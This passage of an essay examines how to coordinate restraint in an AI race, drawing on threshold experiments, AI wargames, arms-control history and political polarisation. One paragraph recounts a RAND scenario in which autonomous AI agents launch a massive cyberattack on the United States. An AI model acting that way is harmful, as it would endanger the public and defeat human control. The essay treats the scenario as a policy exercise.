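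A second experiment, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, explains why. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. In one version, everybody knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had bought their chips.

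If the range is 100 to 200, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the group. If the range is 145 to 155, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by ten points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer, who therefore gains from buying it as long as the others do their part. The buyer breaks even when the range is 15.8 chips wide. In the terms used for AI developers, the game is a stag hunt if the range is narrower than that and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

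| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Results for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it is the last chip needed | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
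| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Between the second row and the third, the uncertainty grew by five chips on each side, and the groups went from a fair chance of safety to none. The last column may be even more relevant to AI. Before buying, each student made a non-binding public pledge. Almost all kept it when the threshold was known, but fewer than one in five did when the range was widest. The students came from the same university in every version, so the difference lies in the incentives, not their honesty.

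This is bad news for AI, but perhaps less bad than it looks, because the break-even width depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the break-even width would have been 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrower than that. A disaster that kills everyone is a far larger loss than any in the laboratory, so the threat of one could in principle keep developers careful even when they are very unsure where the danger begins. That works only if they believe the threat is real and the loss outweighs what they would give up by being careful, which for a leading AI company is much more than a chip was worth in the experiment.

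The disagreement about AI is also wider than anything in these experiments, since some experts reject the idea of superintelligence altogether. The students knew the range and the odds within it, which nobody knows for AI. It is unclear how much this matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports that some experimenters found that groups did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was than when they knew nothing about the thresholds, while others found no significant effect.

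If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, better measurement might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They kept the groups of six and the ten rounds, but a group that missed the target was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the target was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without notice, some of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

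Hurlstone and colleagues compared the four versions by counting the groups that gave at least $120, the average target in each. Nine out of ten groups did so when they knew the target, and three out of ten when they knew only the widest range. Four did with the vaguer warning and seven with the more precise one. With only ten groups in each version, even the rise from three to seven could be chance. Only two of the groups with the more precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although that would have cost each player just $22.

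A test showing developers that they were within 10% of losing control might therefore help, but no existing test is that precise. METR's estimates of what models can do have wide margins of error, and it is harder still to establish when those abilities become dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where scientists can't narrow the range enough, countries need a way to enforce restraint, because fear of the disaster will not be enough. Warning people about the danger is still worthwhile despite the uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

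### Unequal wealth and the chance to talk

Countries and companies start with unequal resources, and they can talk to one another. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on the effects of both, with 240 students at Magdeburg. They played Milinski's game with a 50% risk, but a computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for three of the players and nothing for the other three, so three players entered the fourth round with €28 and three with €40. The "rich" players were therefore those who had not yet contributed to the common fund. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements during the game about how much they intended to give.

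| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that inequality makes success harder and that communication increases it dramatically. The results are consistent with both conclusions, but the numbers are small. If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five and two would still appear by chance about one time in six. The jump from two to six is a little more convincing but also falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

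In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave €3.17 on average in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end of the game, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each put in about €20. In the failed groups, the rich had given €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Poor players would not make up for rich ones who held back. The two sides also disagreed about what was fair, with 90% of the poor thinking the rich should pay more from then on, compared with 62% of the rich.

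Poorer players do not always hold out like this. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version of the game with players who started with between €20 and €60, and those with less tended to contribute a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. The poor in Tavoni's groups may have been less patient because the computer had already made them pay for everyone else. A country that is behind in AI might well feel the same when the leader proposes a pause. If so, the leader would do better to give up something substantial early than to ask for equal sacrifices from then on, though the behaviour of students with €28 is weak evidence for how countries would act.

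Pledges worked in Magdeburg because people kept them. After the second announcement, groups with unequal starts pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and gave €31.80. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, only 18% of players kept their pledges. Promises seem to help people who want to cooperate but are unsure about the others, and to do little for people who gain by cheating. AI companies already exchange many statements of intent, and how much these help depends on which situation the companies are in.

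In Milinski's version with a 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded, compared with five in ten of Tavoni's equal groups, which faced the same risk and target. Differences between the students and laboratories may explain some of the gap. But in Tavoni's version, the computer had already paid three rounds of everyone's share. From then on, a player who paid the rest kept €20, while one who stopped kept €17 on average. This small head start, which nobody had to volunteer for, may have been enough to make cooperating the better choice.

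Most of these players were students from one university, with no reason to dislike each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that letting players share how they felt about the group and its prospects improved results even in culturally mixed groups. Cooperative players kept paying when their group fell behind, though the communication had no effect on committed free riders.

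Political opponents are a harder case, because they have a reason to expect the worst of each other. In *Hate Trumps Love* (2024), Dimant had Americans who loved or hated Donald Trump play games for money with people from either camp. They cooperated less with the other camp, mainly because they expected little cooperation from it. Their own unwillingness to cooperate mattered much less. Such low expectations can be enough to turn a stag hunt into a race. The finding is also mildly encouraging, because a wrong belief about the other side is easier to correct than real hostility. However, these were private choices about small sums, and a politician who compromises with opponents has to justify it to supporters.

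### What the laboratory can and cannot establish

The strength of all these experiments is random assignment. When Barrett and Dannenberg widened the range and cooperation collapsed, they could be confident that the wider range was the cause, because almost nothing else had changed. Nobody can isolate a cause this way in the history of arms control, because treaties differ from one another in many ways.

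The experiments also have clear weaknesses. Each condition had only ten groups, so the large effects are believable but the smaller ones are not. The stakes were about the price of a dinner. Students played most of the games and decided for themselves, whereas a minister or chief executive has to satisfy voters or shareholders. The rules also leave out some of the hardest parts of the AI problem, because players can't hide what they gave, they all face the same loss, and nobody wins a prize for being the last to show restraint. The experiments are good evidence about what makes cooperation easier or harder, but we can't infer much from them about how likely the United States and China are to cooperate.

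### Exercises with officials and AI experts

Exercises on AI have the opposite strengths. They deal with AI directly, and many of the players are people who might take part in the real decisions.

The longest-running exercise is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' observations from 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but then often struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because rivals could steal a team's lead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always involved coordination between players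 whose first incentive was to compete.

That last finding is weaker support for coordination than it sounds, because the designers wrote the rules. If a game makes unrestrained racing dangerous, players who race will do badly, and this reflects the designers' beliefs about AI more than AI itself. The players' behavior is better evidence, because the rules left them free to refuse or break an agreement. AI also changes faster than the designers can revise the game, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

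Facilitators can affect the outcome too, even when they try not to. In one online role-play of the AI race, the Alphabet player worked on AGI in breach of a US-led agreement, then openly admitted it. The move surprised the game master, and the agreement failed. The game master thought afterwards that a real company would have kept the work secret, and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. Facilitators also choose which roles to include. A three-hour AI game that the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran for 30 students and staff in December 2024 included an environmental activist and an investigative journalist who could expose the teams' questionable dealings. Including a journalist probably makes such dealings easier to detect.

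RAND runs the largest programme, called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play members of the US National Security Council for two hours. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend one to the president. Then the crisis gets worse and they do it again.

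The scenario that bears most directly on a race is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players' advice depended mostly on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

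The race models would predict this, and it is useful to know that experienced people reason in roughly that way. But it doesn't establish that fear of China makes people want to race. Someone who already favours racing may naturally stress the Chinese threat, and RAND's exercises can't separate these two explanations because RAND did not assign beliefs at random. Everybody at the table also plays an American official, so the players can recommend an understanding with China but never find out whether China would accept it or keep to it.

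"Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times, is less directly about coordination. A huge cyberattack hits the United States, and for the first half nobody knows who is behind it. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second half, they learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible. A rogue AI could in theory unite rival states against a common enemy, but if identifying it takes a week, as it does in this scenario, those states could already be fighting each other. Players therefore placed a high value on tracing an attack quickly and on having a plan before it happened.

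In a third scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in their own *Infinite Potential* report, ran it ten times with 119 people, including senior government officials. Few experiments on cooperation have had such senior players. But the officials lost nothing if they recommended a reckless policy in the two-hour exercise, whereas students in Milinski's game took home less money if they misjudged the group.

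*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence. It draws on about 25 tabletop games that its forecasters ran to work out how governments and companies might react. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. Because the games helped shape the scenario, the two are not independent pieces of evidence.

RAND intends to look for trends once it has enough runs of each scenario. Having run hundreds of simulations, it could also assign groups to different conditions at random, which is the main advantage of laboratory experiments. For example, it could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups in "Two Moonshots" that inspectors can see inside China's data centres, and tell the other half that they cannot. If the first half recommended an understanding with China much more often, that would be better evidence on the value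 of inspection than either the experiments with students or the exercises with officials have produced so far.

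## How earlier dangerous technologies were restrained

Governments and scientists have restrained dangerous technologies before, with far more at stake than in any laboratory game. These cases can't prove why an attempt succeeded or failed, but we can compare them more easily by asking the same questions of each. Who stood to gain by ignoring the restraint, and could others tell if they did? Did the dangerous technology have a substitute? How many parties had to agree, and had the technology already harmed anyone?

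### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments did fairly little about the theory until 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone above its station at Halley Bay. Two years later, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and use of CFCs.

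The chemical company DuPont told the US Congress in 1987 that no imminent crisis demanded unilateral regulation, yet US manufacturers already supported new international controls. These positions were compatible because a firm bound only by American rules would lose sales to foreign rivals, while a treaty would bind the rivals too. It also helped that chemists could develop substitutes and that the big producers were well placed to sell them.

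Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries froze CFC production in 1989 and ended it by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund with pledges of $3.1 billion for 1991 to 2005 helped them convert their factories. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out brought little advantage. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

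Some producers broke the ban. Russian factories supplied a black market in the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone had been making one of the banned gases since about 2012, probably in eastern Asia. China then announced that it had found and closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China were back to their earlier level. Detecting the violation took about six years, which was soon enough for a gas that does its damage over decades but would be far too slow in an AI race.

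The incentives were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that uncontrolled emissions would cause over 150 million extra skin cancers and 3 million deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Given this forecast, the United States arguably had reason to cut its own production whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The protocol is good evidence that countries can coordinate when restraint requires little sacrifice and cheating can be detected in the atmosphere, but AI developers would have to give up far more.

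### Controlling the atom in 1946 and 1968

In March 1946 a US committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to a new United Nations commission in June. Only the United States had the bomb then, and under Baruch's plan it would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament to come first. It declined to endorse the plan that December, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

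Historians disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The first explanation fits the models of unequal rivals, in which a laggard refuses a pause that would keep it behind. But the other causes were present too, so even a fairer plan might have failed.

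Even so, the attempt was more serious than it looks in hindsight. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951, powerful people considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. The shock of the bomb made this possible, but the opportunity lasted only a few years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to build any, in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible because both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Export controls and sanctions support the treaty, which all but four nations had joined by 2018 (Congressional Research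 Service, 2018). The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine had them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and some countries had little need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

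The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that were ahead. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after 1968 and reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. An AI agreement like this could keep dangerous models from new countries and terrorists while the leading developers kept racing each other. That would be worth having, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI or of a few people using it to rule.

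### The biological weapons treaty and the programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. States signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975 without any inspectors. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so by joining it gave up little it still wanted.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, an agency that passed for a civilian research organisation and grew into the largest biological weapons programme known. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and engineered microbes to resist many antibiotics. Its cover was plausible because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax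 escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat, and even this accident did not settle whether the country was breaking the convention.

In 1989, the Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed this in 1992. Insiders can expose a secret programme, but it took 15 years for one of the more than 30,000 people in this one to do so. In the game for two developers, an agreement needed a 44% chance of catching a cheat before the cheat could benefit. The Soviet Union presumably thought its chance of getting caught was far lower.

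The convention has 189 parties, and most of them may well have complied. The trouble is that nobody can be sure. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, note that major powers blocked a system of checks for it in 2001. They sorted 128 arms control agreements, made between 1817 and 2021, by how closely anyone oversees them:

- In the strictest group, an independent body can confirm what states report.
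- In the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Some agreements only give members a way to raise concerns.
- Nearly 40% have no oversight of any kind.

Governments made seventeen new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think rivals accept inspectors when the other side's cheating could destroy them and they have no other way to detect it. If so, strict checks on AI will become politically possible only once governments are quite frightened.

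Using the same database, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the gap between how many states signed it and how many went on to ratify it, which made it legally binding on them. If anything, agreements with more checks had slightly smaller gaps. This is mildly encouraging, given the common worry that strict inspection scares countries away. But the database contains only agreements that states managed to conclude, so it would not include a plan that failed because it involved too much inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

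### Scientists who limited themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its likely danger, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

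This is a rare example of people stopping before anyone was hurt. But they gave up very little, because the pause lasted less than a year, few laboratories could do the work, and there was not yet an industry to lose money. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, since academics get credit for an experiment by publishing it, which would have exposed them. Public funders soon wrote similar rules into their grants, which gave scientists another reason to comply.

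Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, was ten months old when the scientists met at Asilomar. It went on to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs, and rules that relied on scientists wanting to publish did not constrain it. Similar pressure may work on an AI company that wants customers and a good reputation, but it would not work on a secret government project.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries banned the cloning of babies, and over the next 25 years nobody credibly reported having done it. However, cloning often fails in animals, and few parents want a cloned child, so there was little temptation to break the bans.

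The temptation is stronger with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. The organisers of an international summit declared in 2015 that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

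Whether the restraint on editing human embryos counts as a success depends on how much harm a single breach would do. By 2018, thousands of scientists could edit genes, and most of them did not edit embryos intended for pregnancy. The twins born from He Jiankui's experiment carry its risks, but the rest of the world had time to respond. If a single developer could build an AI system that nobody could stop, the same level of compliance would not prevent a disaster.

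### Studies of what treaties achieve

These famous cases may not be typical. In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to survey the evidence on treaties of every kind. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

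Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the combined studies showed no significant benefit. A few treaties seem to have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. One explanation they suggest is that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences if they don't comply.

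Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that inspection does little good unless countries caught cheating are punished. An AI agreement would still need inspectors, because countries can't punish cheating they haven't detected.

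Treaties negotiated among a few countries also tended to do better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five. That is encouraging for AI, where two countries matter most, but a small group helps only if it includes the right members. Wan and colleagues offer the ban on cluster munitions as a hopeful precedent, but it attracted 111 states without the United States, Russia or China.

Treaties' effects were larger when researchers measured them soon after countries signed. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, and the attention they attract, may change behaviour more than the law does. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty gets credit for an earlier decision.

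The synthesis is a reason to distrust treaties without penalties, but it is weak evidence on arms control. Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union and would exclude an AI agreement between the United States and China. Few researchers have measured the effects of security treaties. The project's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, did not include security among its examples of the fields it would compare. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not had enough rigorous study, and a handful of studies that find no effect do not show that there is none.

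Some of the most important treaties are also hard to study in this way. If nearly every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, there are few outsiders to compare with the members. And if a treaty lowers the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, decades of peace would be only weak evidence that it worked.

### AI beside the earlier cases

The table gives rough judgements about how AI compares.

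| Technology | Commercial value | Visibility | Who had to cooperate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes | High, because the gases show up in the air | A few large producers and their governments | Decades |
| Nuclear weapons | None, though nuclear power has some | Fairly high, because they need large plants and rare materials | Two superpowers, then every state able to build a bomb | Years |
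| Biological weapons | None, though the same equipment makes medicines | Low | Any state with modern laboratories | Years |
| Gene splicing and embryo editing | Low at first | High for published work, low for secret work | A few laboratories in 1974, thousands by 2018 | Years |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High for large data centres, low for what runs in them | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China | Months |

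AI's commercial value and speed are bigger obstacles to restraint than they were for any of the other technologies. Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose objections Hatz collects, stress that AI is a general-purpose technology. Countries could give up CFCs and keep refrigerators, or give up the bomb and keep nuclear power stations, but giving up the most capable AI might also mean giving up new medicines and much of their economic growth. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the start. Because AI is software, anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in minutes, which nobody can do with uranium. There has also been no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real.

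Speed may be an even bigger problem. Twenty-three years passed between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and about two between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing at the pace METR estimates, it would increase about a hundredfold in two years. Even a treaty negotiated as quickly as the Montreal Protocol might then describe systems that were no longer in use.

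The usual reply is that governments can control the hardware instead of the software. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear inspections and argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the best models for binding controls on AI. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, favour controlling chips too but admit that the comparison with uranium is limited. Chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect, and controlling chips does much less once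 somebody has released a trained model.

The reply is convincing for the next few models that need enormous data centres, but less so for models that already exist or for methods that would let a small data centre do the work of a large one. Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted work from prohibited work, because a data centre designing drugs looks just like one training a more dangerous model. The Soviet Union exploited a similar ambiguity when it hid biological weapons research inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, despite having joined a treaty that banned such weapons but had no provisions for verification. Whether technical methods could distinguish the two uses of a data centre is a practical question.

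The objection that AI has general uses is also weaker against a narrow agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed nuclear power, and an AI treaty could limit only the training of models more capable than existing ones. Developers would still lose a lot of money, but hospitals and schools could keep the AI they already had.

### What a choice of cases can hide

Counting these cases will not give a success rate, because the result would depend on whether a treaty counts as a success when nine states still have nuclear weapons, and on which other technologies are included. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early control of nuclear technology is a sample of one, and that the historical record may be biased.

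Historians also tend to study technologies that somebody wanted badly enough to fight over. A government that quietly dropped a dangerous idea in its first year may have left no treaty or archive, which would make restraint look rarer than it is. But countries often find it easiest to ban what they have little use for, as the United States did with biological weapons, so a list made up mostly of bans would make restraint look easier than it will be for AI.

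The historical record is also biased towards survival, because nobody could have written a history of arms control after a full nuclear war. Survival since 1945 is therefore weaker evidence of good management than it seems, and some of it may have been luck.

Secret cheating also distorts the record. A historian writing in 1988 could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, since almost every outsider who suspected otherwise lacked proof. The following year, the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected and revealed his country's secret biological weapons program. Other treaties without inspectors may look successful only because no insider has exposed violations.

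## Political polarisation in industrialised countries

An agreement to restrain AI needs governments that can pass laws and keep their promises after the next election. Both are harder when supporters of rival parties dislike and distrust each other, which political scientists call affective polarisation. This differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still dislike each other for how they vote.

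### Where the dislike has grown

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and its only rival 30 has a gap of 50. With several rivals, researchers average the gaps and give larger parties more weight. For example, a voter might give 80 to their own party, 40 to a party with 30% of all supporters and 20 to a party with 10%. The gaps are 40 and 60, and the larger rival counts three times as much, so the voter's score is 45. The country's score is the average across voters.

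Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, measured affective polarization in twelve rich democracies, using 149 surveys from about four decades. In the United States, the average gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the opposing party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table gives each country's trend in points per decade.

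| Country | Whole period | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

Six of the twelve countries became less polarised over the whole period, so growing hostility is not inevitable in rich democracies. The second column shows rises in ten countries, but most of those figures are based on only three to seven surveys. Only the American rise and the German fall since 2000 are clearly distinguishable from no change.

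Some of the rankings also depend on how polarisation is measured. With a coarser rating scale, Switzerland's rise is steeper than America's. If only the two largest parties are counted, Japan's slight fall becomes a rise of 23 points per decade, based on three surveys. People who rate a party may also be thinking of its politicians, whom they often like less than its ordinary voters.

The countries where polarisation has risen most steeply are not necessarily the most polarised. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines (Also) in Europe* (2020), Andres Reiljan compared the United States with 22 European democracies and found that partisan hostility was stronger in much of southern and central eastern Europe than in the United States, and weaker in the north-west.

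Boxell and colleagues also looked for causes and found that voters had tended to grow more hostile to each other in countries where politicians had moved further apart. They found no such link with growing inequality or internet news. Twelve countries are too few to establish a cause, and angry voters may drive politicians apart as much as divided politicians make voters angry. But if voters do follow politicians, it matters a great deal for AI whether party leaders take opposite sides on it.

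More recent data come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to score countries. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that between 2015 and 2025 public deliberation got worse in 26 countries and better in 11. Deliberation here means that governments give reasons for what they do and respect counterarguments. The United States ranks near the top of the countries whose governments have become less likely to justify their decisions. These scores measure how governments behave, not how voters feel. They are also judgements, though V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each item so that no single opinion dominates.

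### How polarisation could get in the way

The most obvious danger of polarisation is that legislatures stop passing laws. The political scientist Sarah Binder found that the US Congress has at times left about three-quarters of prominent issues unresolved. But James Curry and Frances Lee show in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most important laws still pass with votes from both parties, much as in the 1970s. So polarisation probably makes it harder to pass a contested AI law, but may do little to stop one that both parties want.

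When Congress can't pass laws, presidents act by executive order, and the next president can cancel the order. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Making and cancelling policy this way may be getting easier, because V-Dem's score for how well Congress constrains the president lost a third of its value in 2025 and is at its lowest in more than a century. Polarised countries don't reverse every policy, though, and Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on China.

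Foreign governments notice the reversals. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and announced in 2025 that it was leaving again. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that partisan conflict makes such reversals more likely and makes bipartisan support for ambitious commitments harder to win. Rachel Myrick tested part of this argument in a survey experiment in Britain, published in 2022. Respondents whom she prompted to think about American polarisation viewed the relationship with the United States more negatively, especially its future. The experiment measured public opinion in a friendly country, and Chinese officials may reason differently.

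The damage could be serious even if nobody acts in bad faith. In the two-developer game with a 50% risk of disaster, each side had to be 78% sure that the other would hold back. If China were certain that the current US president would keep an AI agreement but saw a one-in-four chance that the next one would abandon it, its confidence would be 75%, below the 78% required. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a president's promise, but two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. The Senate did approve the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

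Fear of China, or of AI itself, may not bring Americans together. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found that threats from abroad did little to reduce polarisation, based on speeches in Congress, opinion polls and an experiment that emphasised a threat from China.

Finally, people who distrust each other may stop agreeing on facts, and a country that can't agree on whether an AI system did something dangerous will struggle to respond. Some of this disagreement is insincere. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans gave much more similar answers to factual questions about politics when they were paid a little for correct answers. Experiments also cast doubt on how much harm dislike does by itself. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood found that making people feel warmer or colder towards the other party did not change their support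 for democratic norms or their willingness to hold their own side's politicians to account. Hostility between voters may be less of an obstacle than the rewards politicians get for refusing to cooperate. Similarly, in the experiment with people who loved or hated Trump, the trouble came mostly from what each camp expected of the other.

### What chatbots do to political opinions

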